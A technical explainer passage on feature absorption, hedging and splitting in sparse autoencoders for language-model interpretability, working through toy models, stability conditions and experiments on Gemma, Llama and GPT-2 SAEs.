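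Snap loss failed in harder toy models. In one, the parent never appeared without at least one of its fourteen children, and the learned feature still contained a component of every child. In another, an SAE with five features faced twenty concepts, fifteen of which had random correlations with the rest. Snap loss gave much cleaner features when those fifteen each occurred in about 10% of inputs, but not when they each occurred in 15%.

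Snap loss made no noticeable difference to reconstruction or to performance on a set of standard benchmarks for SAEs trained on a language model. The experimenters took this to mean that hedging in real models is either very large or too small to notice, but we can't tell which from this result.

### Hedging in language-model SAEs

No one has a list of a language model's true concepts, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. If an existing feature contains part of a missing concept, it should lose that part once the concept gets its own feature. They added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it, along with a copy without the new features, on the same text. They then compared the directions of the original features in the two versions.

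The hedging degree measures how much of the change in each original feature's direction lies in the space spanned by the 64 new features. It subtracts the amount that lies in the space spanned by 64 random directions, then averages over all the original features. The comparison uses dictionary directions rather than encoders because absorption changes a parent's encoder but not its dictionary direction.

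They ran the test on Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and on Meta's smaller Llama-3.2-1b. Each SAE trained on 250 million tokens before the extension and another 250 million after it. On Gemma, the width ranged from 128 to 65,536 features. The hedging degree was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below, and it fell as the width grew but never reached zero. The layer and the average number of active features mattered much less. SAEs with a BatchTopK encoder, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, had more hedging than SAEs with a penalty on summed activations.

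These results are weaker evidence than those from the toy models. Adding a fixed set of 64 new features widens the narrowest dictionary by half and the widest by 0.1%. Even if each new feature disturbed the same number of old ones at every width, the average change would be much smaller in the widest dictionary, so some of the decline with width may come from the measure itself.

The random baseline is also rather easy to exceed. A language model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. New features will tend to lie in the high-variance directions, and so will any drift in the old features during further training. The two can therefore overlap more than the random baseline without any hedging. No SAE reached zero, as the theory predicts, but that result doesn't measure how contaminated a typical feature is.

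Chanin and colleagues added one feature to an SAE of width 8,192 on Gemma. The new feature fired on HTML links to CSS stylesheets, the files that set a web page's appearance. The existing feature that lost the largest component along the new feature's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets and other files. Stylesheet links are one kind of "rel" link, and the broader "rel" feature had contained some of the stylesheet concept until that concept got its own feature.

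Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than supervised methods at detecting and steering concepts, but they didn't test this directly. Hedging is a particular problem for Matryoshka SAEs, which nest narrow dictionaries inside wider ones, and the paper proposes a way to rebalance them.

### Range and correlation

In Dorrell's account, whether a missing concept leaks into a feature depends on how widely the concept varies while the feature is inactive. In the hedging account, it depends on whether the concept and the feature are correlated. The toy results let us compare the two accounts for missing concepts whose directions are perpendicular to the feature's.

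| Missing concept | Range while the feature is silent | Correlation with the feature | Effect on the feature's direction in toy SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the feature | Full | None | None |
| Strict child | Single value | Positive | Tilts towards it, even at a high penalty |
| More common with the feature | Full | Positive | Tilts towards it at a low penalty |
| Less common with the feature | Full | Negative | Tilts away from it, even at a high penalty |
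| Strict parent | Full | Positive | Tilts towards it |

Under both accounts, an independent concept can stay in the residual and a strict child will leak. The accounts are also compatible on the last three rows, where the concept leaks even though the range is full. Equation 8 describes the residual after the dictionary's directions have adjusted to the data, and by then those directions contain the correlated part of the missing concept. A wide range therefore means only that the rest of the concept can stay in the residual. The correlation predicts whether a feature's direction will be contaminated.

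The range account explains better why a strict child is special. Chanin and colleagues describe hierarchy as a very strong form of correlation, but it need not be strong. The correlation coefficient between "dog" and "labrador" is 0.40 when labradors are a fifth of dog inputs and only 0.09 when they are 1%. What sets a strict child apart from a concept that is merely more common with the feature is that a higher penalty offers no protection. In Dorrell's terms, the hull is a single point at every penalty strength. In the toy SAEs, a response to the child never makes the feature fire on a new input, so there is no extra activity to penalise. (A concept that is less common with the feature also leaks at a high penalty, but its range is full, so the hull doesn't explain that case.)

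A rare child concept leaks only slightly into the parent's feature. When labradors are 1% of dog inputs, the residual on a labrador has length 0.99, compared with 1 if the dog feature ignored breed completely.

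## Why can "dog" and "labrador" not both keep a feature of their own?

If a dictionary has room for only one feature, the best one points roughly along "dog" and leaves most of "labrador" in the residual. A second feature could recover what is missing. However, a pair in which the "dog" feature doesn't fire on labradors reconstructs the same inputs with less total activation than the preferred pair, in which the "dog" feature fires on every dog and the "labrador" feature also fires when the dog is a labrador.

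### One activation instead of two

A labrador has the activation (1, 1). Perpendicular features for "dog" and "labrador" reconstruct it with an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature along (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the two concepts, reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. We can call this feature "labrador that is a dog".

With λ = 0.1 and a zero bias, shrinkage changes the numbers slightly:

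| Input | Total activation, separate features | Loss, separate features | Total activation, merged feature | Loss, merged feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog of another breed | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Labrador | 1.80 | 0.38 | 1.31 | 0.27 |

The merged feature does not worsen reconstruction. The squared length of the labrador's residual even falls from 0.02 to 0.01, because one active feature shrinks instead of two. If dogs appear in a quarter of inputs and labradors in 5%, the average loss falls from 0.057 to 0.052.

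Training can reach the merged feature gradually. Suppose the "labrador" feature's direction contains δ parts "dog" to one part "labrador". On a labrador it then supplies δ of "dog", so the "dog" feature has to supply only 1 − δ. Leaving shrinkage aside, the total activation is

√(1 + δ²) + 1 − δ

This falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, where the "dog" feature reaches zero. Past that point, the reconstruction would contain too much "dog", and no feature could subtract it. Every small step away from the separate features lowers the loss, so they are not a local optimum.

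Merging reduces total activation more when the child's own part is stronger. If "labrador" has strength 3 and "dog" has strength 1, separate features need a total activation of 4 and the merged feature needs 3.16. Including "dog" in the merged feature adds only 0.16 to the total activation, compared with 1 for a separate "dog" feature.

A penalty on the number of active features also favours the merger, since one feature fires on a labrador instead of two. But a partial merger doesn't reduce this penalty, because both features stay active until δ reaches 1.

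### What the "dog" feature now detects

After the merger, the "dog" feature still points along "dog" and fires only on dogs, but it no longer fires on labradors. If labradors are 20% of dogs, its recall, the share of dogs on which it fires, is 80%.

Recall falls further whenever another breed gains a feature. The shares below are invented for illustration.

| Latest breed to gain a feature | Share of dogs | Recall of the "dog" feature | Features needed to detect every dog |
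|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 1 |
| Labrador | 20% | 80% | 2 |
| German shepherd | 15% | 65% | 3 |
| Poodle | 10% | 55% | 4 |
| Beagle | 5% | 50% | 5 |

A wider dictionary can therefore have a worse "dog" feature than a narrow one. The feature's direction also tilts towards the average of the breeds that still have no feature, for the same reason that a lone "dog" feature tilts towards "labrador".

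The "dog" feature can still fire on some labradors if the strength of "dog" varies. The merged feature supplies "dog" and "labrador" in fixed proportions, so when a labrador has an unusually strong "dog" part, the "dog" feature makes up the difference. With the merged direction fixed and λ = 0.1, the "dog" feature starts to fire on a labrador when the strength of "dog" exceeds 1.06. At a strength of 1.3, its activation is 0.24 on a labrador and 1.2 on another breed, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still miss the labrador.

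### The condition on pairs of features

Dorrell derives a condition that rules out the separate pair without comparing it with any particular alternative. For each feature k, let

rₖ = zₖ/mean[zₖ] − 1

This is the feature's activation relative to its mean. It equals −1 wherever the feature is silent, and it averages to zero over all inputs. Equation 6 then says that for every feature j,

(−wⱼ·w₁, …, −wⱼ·wₘ) lies in hull{(r₁, …, rₘ) on the inputs where zⱼ = 0}

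For a single pair, minus their cosine wⱼ·wₖ must lie between the lowest and highest values that rₖ takes while feature j is silent.

Equation 6 follows from relation (3) and equation 7. Setting the pattern δ = zₖ − mean[zₖ] in equation 7 makes the left-hand side −wⱼ·cov(e, zₖ), which equals −λ · mean[zₖ] · (wⱼ·wₖ) by relation (3). The right-hand side is λ times the hull of zₖ − mean[zₖ] on the inputs where feature j is silent. Dividing both sides by λ · mean[zₖ] gives equation 6 for one pair, and using all the features' patterns together gives the full version.

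The penalty strength λ cancels out, so changing it cannot make an unstable pair of features stable, as long as λ stays above zero.

Suppose feature j is "dog", feature k is "labrador", and each fires exactly when its concept is present. Whenever "dog" does not fire, neither does "labrador", so r for "labrador" is −1 on all those inputs and the hull is the single point −1. The cosine between the two features must then be 1, so they point in the same direction and are one feature stored twice. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain two features with different directions if one fires only when the other does.

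Swapping the roles of "dog" and "labrador" adds no further constraint. When "labrador" is inactive, "dog" is sometimes active and sometimes inactive, so its r ranges from −1 to 3, which allows every possible cosine. The pair fails because of what happens on inputs without dogs.

A highly correlated pair can still pass. Suppose the network also uses the "labrador" direction for the Canadian region of Labrador, so "labrador" occasionally occurs without "dog". On those inputs, r for "labrador" is about 19, the hull extends from −1 to 19, and even a perpendicular pair passes.

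Passing is necessary but not sufficient, and a few exceptions may not be enough to keep the features separate. With λ = 0.1, the merged feature lowers the loss by 0.107 on each ordinary labrador and raises it by 0.44 on each "labrador" without a dog. In a two-feature dictionary, the merged version has a lower loss than the fully separate one unless at least about a fifth of "labrador" inputs lack "dog". At λ = 0.01, about 2% is enough to reverse the result. A partial tilt may have a lower loss than either version. A loose hierarchy can thus avoid full absorption if the penalty is weak, but a strict one can't.

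### Two ways to make features exclusive

The merged dictionary passes equation 6 because its two features never fire together. "Dog, but not a labrador" fires on 20% of inputs and "labrador that is a dog" on 5%. When one feature is not firing, r for the other is either −1 or 4 if the other is "dog, but not a labrador", and either −1 or 19 if it is "labrador that is a dog". The cosine between the two features is 0.71, and −0.71 lies between the two values of r in each case.

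For any number of mutually exclusive categories, Dorrell gives an exact condition. Let qⱼ be the share of inputs in category j, and suppose that some inputs belong to no category. The features are stable against changes of this kind if and only if, for every feature k,

the sum over all other features j of qⱼ(1 − wₖ·wⱼ) is at most 1

If the features are perpendicular, the sum is the combined frequency of the other categories, which is always below 1, so the condition holds. For dog breeds the sum is half as large, because each merged breed feature contains the same "dog" part, which gives any two of them a cosine of 0.5. The condition can fail only if some directions oppose each other, and even then it holds for every arrangement if at least half of all inputs belong to no category.

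The condition that some inputs belong to no category matters because perpendicular or positively aligned breed features would fail if a dataset contained only dogs, each of exactly one breed. The bias can represent one of the categories as well as what all the inputs share. With two breeds, for example, the bias could represent one, and a single feature could add the difference whenever the other appears.

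Splitting and absorption both turn "dog" and its breeds into mutually exclusive features. Splitting drops the general "dog" feature, while absorption keeps it for the breeds that have no feature of their own. Dorrell treats absorption as a case of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues distinguish feature splitting from absorption more sharply, for a practical reason. One of the SAEs they studied had separate features for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". They consider such a split harmless, and sometimes useful, because a researcher can easily identify both features. A dictionary with absorption has the same mathematical form, but the absorbed feature's label is misleading. The strongest examples of a "dog" feature may all be dogs, and a researcher can't tell from them that the feature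 misses labradors.

### Absorption in a four-feature SAE

Chanin and colleagues showed that ordinary training leads to absorption even when the SAE has enough features for every concept. Their toy data contained four concepts, each with strength 1, whose directions were perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space. The first concept occurred in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. They trained an SAE with four features on 100 million of these activations.

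When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each, and each feature's direction exactly matched its concept's. The first two concepts still occurred together in 1.25% of inputs, but the second occurred without the first in 3.75%, and a merged feature would have reconstructed those inputs badly.

Chanin and colleagues then let the second concept (the child) occur only when the first (the parent) did, and kept the child's overall frequency at 5%. The parent's feature kept the right direction but stopped firing whenever the child was present. The child's feature still fired on the child, but its direction was now the sum of both concepts' directions. The features for the other two concepts, which were unrelated to the pair, did not change. The penalty coefficient was only 0.00003, so absorption did not depend on a heavy penalty. This fits with λ cancelling in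 equation 6, although real training could in principle have stopped short of the optimum.

The result also shows that a one-pass encoder can produce absorption. In the dog example, the encoder for "dog" can compute "dog" minus "labrador", which gives 1 on another breed and 0 on a labrador. The encoder for the merged feature can compute √2 times "labrador". If each then subtracts λ = 0.1 and sets negative values to zero, the activations are exactly those of ideal dictionary learning, even though the two feature directions overlap.

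Absorption thus changes the encoder of the parent feature, "dog", and the dictionary direction of the child feature, "labrador". The "dog" feature will therefore look perfect to someone who compares only dictionary directions. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between encoders and dictionary directions might help detect absorption, though they note that such mismatches can have other causes.

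### Till's earlier argument about combinations

Till (2024) made a more general argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, some months before Chanin and colleagues named absorption. He asked whether SAEs learn the network's individual concepts or common combinations of them, and considered two common concepts that often occur together and a third that is rare. An SAE with three features could give one to each concept. Or it could use one for the first concept alone, one for the second alone, and one for both together. With the second dictionary, only one feature has to activate when the two common concepts occur together, but the rare concept has no feature.

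Till argued that the combination gets the last feature if the third concept is rare enough and the penalty strong enough. He gave no threshold, but one can be calculated for the dog example if the directions are perpendicular, the strengths are all 1 and the bias is zero. A feature for the combination then lowers the loss by (4 − 2√2)λ − λ² each time the two concepts occur together, and a feature for the third concept lowers it by (1 − λ)² each time that concept occurs. At λ = 0.1, these reductions are 0.107 and 0.81, so the combination gets the feature if it occurs more than 7.6 times as often as the third concept. At λ = 0.3, the threshold falls to 1.9 times as often.

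An SAE can lack a feature for a rare concept because it has used its features for combinations of concepts that already had their own. The rare concept then remains in the residual, or leaks into other features if it is correlated with them. In Till's case, the combination needs an extra feature because each concept also occurs alone. A strict child, such as "labrador", never occurs without its parent, so its own feature can also represent the combination, and the SAE doesn't need an extra one.

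Till used this to reinterpret feature splitting in an earlier study by the AI company Anthropic. In that study, an SAE with 512 features had one for "the" in mathematical prose, while an SAE with 16,384 features had separate ones for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Anthropic suggested that wider SAEs might be converging on very fine-grained concepts in the network. Till suggested instead that the network has separate concepts for "the", for mathematics and for each topic, and that the SAE learns features for their combinations. He also doubted that a wider SAE would solve the problem, since two concepts can combine in many proportions and each common proportion could take up another feature.

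He proposed penalising the cosine similarity between features, which would discourage merged directions. A commenter tried a version of this on a one-layer model and reported that the reconstruction score fell slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active features. That suggests the penalty does little harm to reconstruction or sparsity, but it doesn't show that the resulting features match the network's concepts.

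### Is absorption a failure of training?

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that absorption occurs because the training problem has too many solutions and training can get stuck at poor ones. The paper's basic objective contains only the reconstruction error, and sparsity comes from the encoder's activation function. The paper assumes that concepts occur independently and so rarely that almost no input contains more than one.

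Under these assumptions, the error is approximately zero whenever the SAE reconstructs each concept correctly on its own. Many dictionaries can do this, including some whose features match no concept. For example, two concepts could lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three features along (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, so that no feature points along either concept. An encoder that measures the input along each feature's direction and sets negative values to zero still reconstructs both concepts exactly, using two features for each.

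Tang and colleagues call this non-identifiability, meaning that perfect reconstruction doesn't determine the features. In this example, the ambiguity comes from leaving out a penalty on summed activation. The penalty would favor two features along the concepts, which need a total activation of 1 for each concept, over the three tilted features, which need 1.41.

Their second result concerns points where training can stall. In their example, one of two features responds to both concepts and reconstructs each as the average of the two, while the other never fires. Small changes to the encoder alone can't reduce the error, and neither can changes to the dictionary alone. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum because a better solution exists. They prove that such points are common whenever the features divide up the concepts so that at least one feature responds to several.

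The paper explains absorption using a parent concept, "Dog", with four breeds. It shows that if some encoder can make one feature respond to all four, another encoder can give one breed, such as the border collie, its own feature and leave the other three sharing one. By the paper's earlier theorem, training can get stuck at that arrangement.

The theorem shows that an absorbed arrangement is possible and can be a stopping point for training, but not that training is more likely to reach it than the alternatives. The independence assumption fits poorly here, since a child concept depends on its parent by definition, and Tang and colleagues represent "Dog" only as a family of breeds.

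Better optimisation should remove absorption if the first explanation is right and absorption is a poor stopping point, but should make it more complete if the absorbed dictionary has a lower loss than the separate one. The four-feature toy SAE supports the second explanation, because it had enough features for every concept and its absorbed solution reconstructed the inputs with less activation. The first explanation, from Tang and colleagues, may still matter for SAEs whose loss has no sparsity penalty, and for dead features, which their theory also covers.

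### When children collapse into their parent

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold for feature absorption, but uses the term for almost the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues describe. In *HiPACE*, the child concepts lose their features and the dictionary keeps one direction for the whole family.

The model has a parent direction v of length 1. Each child i has the direction v + αrᵢ, where rᵢ is perpendicular to v and represents what is special about that child, and α measures how much the child differs from its siblings. When k children are present, the input is the sum of their directions, so it contains k times the parent. For example, a passage comparing a labrador with a poodle would contain "dog" at double strength.

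The objective is the squared error plus λ for each active feature. (This λ penalises a count, so its values aren't comparable with those in the dog example.) Zhang and colleagues compare two dictionaries:

- With one feature per child, the error is zero and k features are active, so the loss is λk.
- With only the parent feature, one feature is active and everything special about the children is lost. The loss is α²k + λ.

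The parent alone is at least as cheap if λ(k − 1) ≥ α²k. The boundary is therefore

λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

for k of at least 2. With α = 0.5, it is 0.5 when two children are present, 0.375 for three and 0.28 for ten. Collapse becomes cheaper when the children differ little or when many occur together. When only one child is present there is no boundary, because both dictionaries use one active feature and the parent's has the larger error. A text about a single labrador therefore never makes the collapse worthwhile in this model.

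In Zhang and colleagues' model, the child features include the parent direction. A dictionary with one feature per child therefore represents "labrador that is a dog", and no separate "dog" feature fires. Chanin and colleagues would already call this splitting or absorption. Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for something closer to leaving "labrador" in the residual. They acknowledge the difference and state that their boundary does not predict the gaps in recall that Chanin and colleagues measured.

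The ideal dictionary, with one feature for the parent and one for what distinguishes each child, never has the lowest loss in this model. It reconstructs the input perfectly but needs k + 1 active features, one more than the dictionary of merged children. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the boundary on synthetic data by calculating the two losses directly, which checks the algebra but not how training behaves. They also looked for signs of the boundary in trained SAEs.

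### Does absorption lose anything?

One might object that a "labrador" feature already implies that a dog is present. The merged direction contains "dog", and the reconstruction is as good as before.

The objection is correct for reconstruction, and an example from a language model supports it. Chanin and colleagues examined an SAE from Gemma Scope, a set that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One feature seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", but on "short" a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. That was about a fifth of the first feature's cosine, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

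Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than zeroing any other feature did. The effect disappeared when the "starts with S" component was removed from the feature's direction beforehand. The letter information had survived in the reconstruction, and the model used it.

The "starts with S" feature still fails as a detector on "short". One could repair a "dog" detector by adding the "labrador" feature, then the "poodle" feature and so on, but this requires knowing which features contain "dog". Looking for directions close to "dog" may not be enough. If we take the probe's direction as the concept, the "short" feature has a cosine of 0.12 with "starts with S", which means the rest of the feature is about eight times as strong as that part. The feature's most obvious meaning also gives no reason to include it in a detector for first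 letters.

A researcher can check a feature for dogs or first letters against a list of breeds or a dictionary. Chanin and colleagues are more worried about concepts such as bias or deceptive behaviour, which have no complete list of cases. A feature that seems to track deception might fail to activate on one kind of deception because a narrower feature has absorbed it, and the examples that activate the broader feature most strongly would not reveal the gap.

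Interventions on the "dog" feature also miss labradors. Setting the feature to zero removes "dog" from the reconstruction of a poodle, which has no feature of its own. On a labrador the feature is already zero, so the intervention leaves "dog" in the reconstruction.

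## Do trained SAEs behave as the theory says?

If absorption gives a lower training loss than separate features for "dog" and "labrador", it should also appear in SAEs trained on language models. Checking this requires a parent concept whose instances are all known in advance. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues used spelling, because it is easy to identify every word that starts with S. Each of these words is a strict child of the concept "starts with S", since a word like "short" never occurs without it.

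### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2b a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation vector at that word. They trained linear probes on 80% of these vectors to predict the word's first letter and tested them on the other 20%. A probe that succeeds on words outside its training set shows that a linear classifier can read the letter from the activation, so they used the probes as the ground truth for the SAEs.

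For each letter, they took the feature in each Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 features whose encoder weights best matched the probe, and measured how well that feature alone identified the letter. No SAE did as well as the probes. The "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short" has an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and the opposite in SAEs with many. Average F1 was highest with about 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best number differed between letters.

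Low recall doesn't by itself show absorption. The SAE may have split the letter into uppercase and lowercase features, or it may have lost the letter altogether. Chanin and colleagues therefore used a stricter procedure:

1. Find all the features that detect the letter. They trained a probe on the best k features and counted another feature as part of a split if adding it raised F1 by more than 0.03.
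2. Collect the words on which all these features are silent but the probe on the original activation is correct.
3. For each word, estimate how much setting each active feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter over the others.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one feature's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

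The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. The cosine threshold is a weak test, because two random directions in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The lead of 1.0 is harder to reach by chance. On "short", the absorbing feature had an effect above 6, while every other feature's effect was well below 0.5.

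Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, several hundred in all. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with fewer active features. It varied a lot between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK SAEs on the Llama model.

The effect of width fits the theory, since each word that gains a feature can drop out of its letter's feature. The effect of sparsity fits less clearly. For a strict child, the penalty strength cancels out of Dorrell's condition, so absorption should be optimal at any penalty above zero. Noise in real features may explain the effect. If the "short" feature sometimes fires on other words, the hierarchy is loose, and a weak penalty may not be enough to cause full absorption. The measure could also contribute, because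 it misses cases where the letter feature still fires weakly or several features absorb the letter together, and both may be more common when many features are active. Chanin and colleagues think their rates are probably underestimates because of these missed cases.

The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2b. By then the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer, so changing features at the word's position has little effect.

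In a related experiment, they tried to change the model's answer by setting the true letter's feature to zero and another letter's feature to its usual level. This worked better with the narrower SAEs. Within a single SAE, the model's answer switched completely to the new letter for some words and didn't change for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because the letter's feature is already inactive on an absorbed word and setting it to zero removes nothing. But they did not report whether the unchanged words were the absorbed ones.

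### Partial absorption

Absorption can also be incomplete. Chanin and colleagues made two new versions of the data for their four-feature toy SAE, one in which the parent's strength varied and one in which the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time.

| Toy data | Strength of parent | Strength of child | Activation of parent's feature | Activation of child's feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
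| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Parent's strength varies | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Parent's strength varies | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Child sometimes alone | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The activations show how much of the parent each child feature has taken over. A vector with one part child and 0.78 parts parent has length 1.27, so in the first version the child's feature supplies 0.78 of the parent. The parent's feature supplies the remaining 0.22 and stops activating when the parent's strength drops below 0.78.

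When the child sometimes occurs alone, its feature takes over only about a third of the parent, which is still more than the theory predicts if the penalty coefficient was 0.00003, as in the main toy experiment. Taking over a share δ of the parent lowers the penalty by about 0.00003 × δ on 95% of the child's inputs and adds about δ² to the squared error on the other 5%, so the δ that minimizes the loss is close to zero. Either the experiment used a larger coefficient or training stopped before the SAE had separated the two concepts.

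The first-letter measure would count only the third row of the table, because it requires the parent's feature not to fire at all. Chanin and colleagues describe a looser version that lets the parent's feature fire weakly and allows several features to absorb the concept together. It also replaces the test of the model's behaviour with the share of the probe's direction that each feature contributes to the reconstruction. This version takes less compute and works at every layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the absorbed information.

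### Absorption in later benchmarks

Absorption has since become a standard part of SAE evaluations. SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, measures it alongside sparse probing and several other tests. Zhang and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs perform best on SAEBench at moderate sparsity.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, drew on earlier absorption tests, including SAEBench's, to compare four SAE designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Each SAE had about 24,000 features, and most had 32 to 80 active per token. TopK SAEs did worse on absorption than both Matryoshka SAEs and the Tree SAE, which lets a feature fire only when its assigned parent feature does. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, did worst.

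The matching-pursuit result bears on the dispute over whether absorption is a failure of training. These SAEs had both the best reconstruction and the worst absorption of the four designs. If absorption came mainly from poor optimisation, we would expect SAEs with better reconstruction to have less of it. The designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but it fits better with the view that absorption is part of a good solution to the training problem.

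### No nested pairs on familiar text

Dorrell tested the condition on pairs of features directly, without labelling any concepts. He used a public SAE with 24,576 features, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with a penalty on summed activation. The SAE was trained on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and he ran it on 65,024 tokens of the same kind of text.

Take two features j and k, and look only at tokens where j is silent. Equation 6 then requires that

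1 − wⱼ·wₖ ≤ the largest value of zₖ/mean[zₖ]

A strict child, such as "labrador" inside "dog", fails because it makes the right-hand side zero.

Dorrell tested every ordered pair among the roughly 3,700 features that fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of the 14 million pairs failed. He then lowered the cutoff to 0.2%, which raised the totals to 8,800 features and 77 million pairs, and again none failed.

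This is less impressive than the number of pairs suggests, because a pair can pass very easily. A feature that fires on 0.5% of tokens at a constant strength has a mean activation of 1/200 of that strength. If its direction is perpendicular to the parent's, the pair passes as long as the feature reaches that mean once while the parent is inactive. For example, a "labrador" feature could fire on 324 labradors and then once, at 1/200 of its usual strength, on a cat that didn't activate the parent feature "dog", and the pair would pass. Trained encoders make small errors like this, so the test can miss features that are effectively nested.

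An optimal dictionary should have no strictly nested pairs, and this SAE has none among its more active features. But two features that fired at random would almost certainly pass this test too, so the result doesn't show that the dictionary is close to optimal.

Even the lower cutoff leaves out 64% of the features. Excluding rare features is reasonable, because a feature that fires only a few times can be nested inside a common one by chance. But narrow concepts such as "labrador" are rare, so many of the most likely child features are not tested.

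### The same SAE on unfamiliar activations

To show that the test can fail, Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations it had not been trained on, starting with those from other layers of GPT-2 on the same tokens. Unexplained variance is the share of the activations' variance left in the residual. A value above 1 means the reconstruction is worse than using the average activation every time.

| Layer | Unexplained variance | Pairs that fail |
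|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

All the failures were strict hierarchies, and each appeared in both halves of the tokens. But they were not independent. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 share one parent feature. That feature fires on all of the first 40 tokens in a passage at layer 6, so any other feature that fires only near the start of a passage is nested inside it. At layer 8, it fires on 6% to 38% of the first 40 tokens, depending on position, and almost never later.

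Dorrell also tested different text on the same layer. English Wikipedia and two other general collections, C4 and the Pile, produced no failures, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. On OpenWebText, the parents in the French and German failures respond to foreign words inside English text, such as "résumé". Their children respond to ordinary English grammar, such as "as" and "like", and the parent is nearly always inactive when they fire. On a French page, the foreign-word feature fires on so many tokens that they include every token where the grammar feature fires.

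One feature responds to islands and beaches in English prose but fires inside nested indentation in Python code, where a feature for stray spaces becomes its parent.

Dorrell suggests using the conditions to detect, with little compute, when a dictionary no longer suits the data. The pair test would catch only severe mismatches. At layers 7 and 9, the unexplained variance is about twice what it is at layer 8, yet no pair fails the test.

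### Testing many features together

Features can pass every pair test and still jointly violate equation 6. In the full condition, one set of weights on the inputs where feature j is silent must account for all the other features at once, and the weights must add up to 1. Each pair requires a share of that total. If the other features fire on different tokens, their shares add up and can exceed 1.

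Dorrell calculated the total weight needed, so a total above 1 is a failure. He took the 25 features that had come closest to failing when tested in pairs, and tested each with up to 100 companions that were also close to failing.

No set failed on OpenWebText, C4, English Wikipedia or the Pile, and the median weight needed with 100 companions was between 0.19 and 0.26. For French and German, the median rose to about 0.6, but again no set failed. On code, 2 of the 25 features failed, and on Python alone, 3 did. The smallest failing sets had between 20 and 80 companions. In the general code sample, no pair within a failing set needed a weight above 0.14 by itself.

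The features in the failing code sets respond to indentation. One fires on almost every indentation space, and the others each fire at a different depth. Each pair of features passes because of a few exceptions, but there are too few exceptions for the whole set to pass.

This test is more demanding than the one on pairs, and the SAE passes it comfortably on familiar text. But it covers only 25 features, fewer than 1% of those in the pair test, and equation 6 applies to all the features in the dictionary together, not to 100 at a time. The search could have missed failures elsewhere.

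### Nested firing without shared meaning

The island feature inside the stray-space feature shows that nested firing need not reflect a hierarchy of concepts. Researchers have nevertheless used nested firing to find parent and child features. They measure the share of the child's activations that occur while the parent is also active, and accept the pair if that share is above a threshold.

Cao and colleagues argue that this method accepts too many unrelated pairs. One feature they examined fires on 20% of tokens, has no apparent meaning, and points close to the direction of greatest variance in the activations. Most of the rarer features they could interpret fire only when this feature does, so the method makes it the parent of nearly all of them.

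A parent with a clear meaning can cause the same problem. Another feature responds to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", and the method gave it three children. Two fired on more specific kinds of time expression, but the third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time feature was only weakly active.

Cao and colleagues add a second requirement to rule out such pairs. They train a probe to predict when the child's feature fires, treat the probe's direction as the true direction of the child's concept, and require both features' directions to align with it. The political feature fails this test because the time feature's direction aligns poorly with the probe's. The test assumes that the child's feature already fires on the right inputs. If "labrador" fires on only some labradors, the probe will learn the same incomplete concept.

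Dorrell's condition applies to nested features whether or not their meanings are related. A "politics" feature that fired only when "time" did would be as unstable as a "labrador" feature nested inside "dog". Cao and colleagues' examples don't contradict his result on GPT-2, because both come from Tree SAEs, which force some features to fire only when others do and don't penalize summed activation.

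### How large a penalty the residual requires

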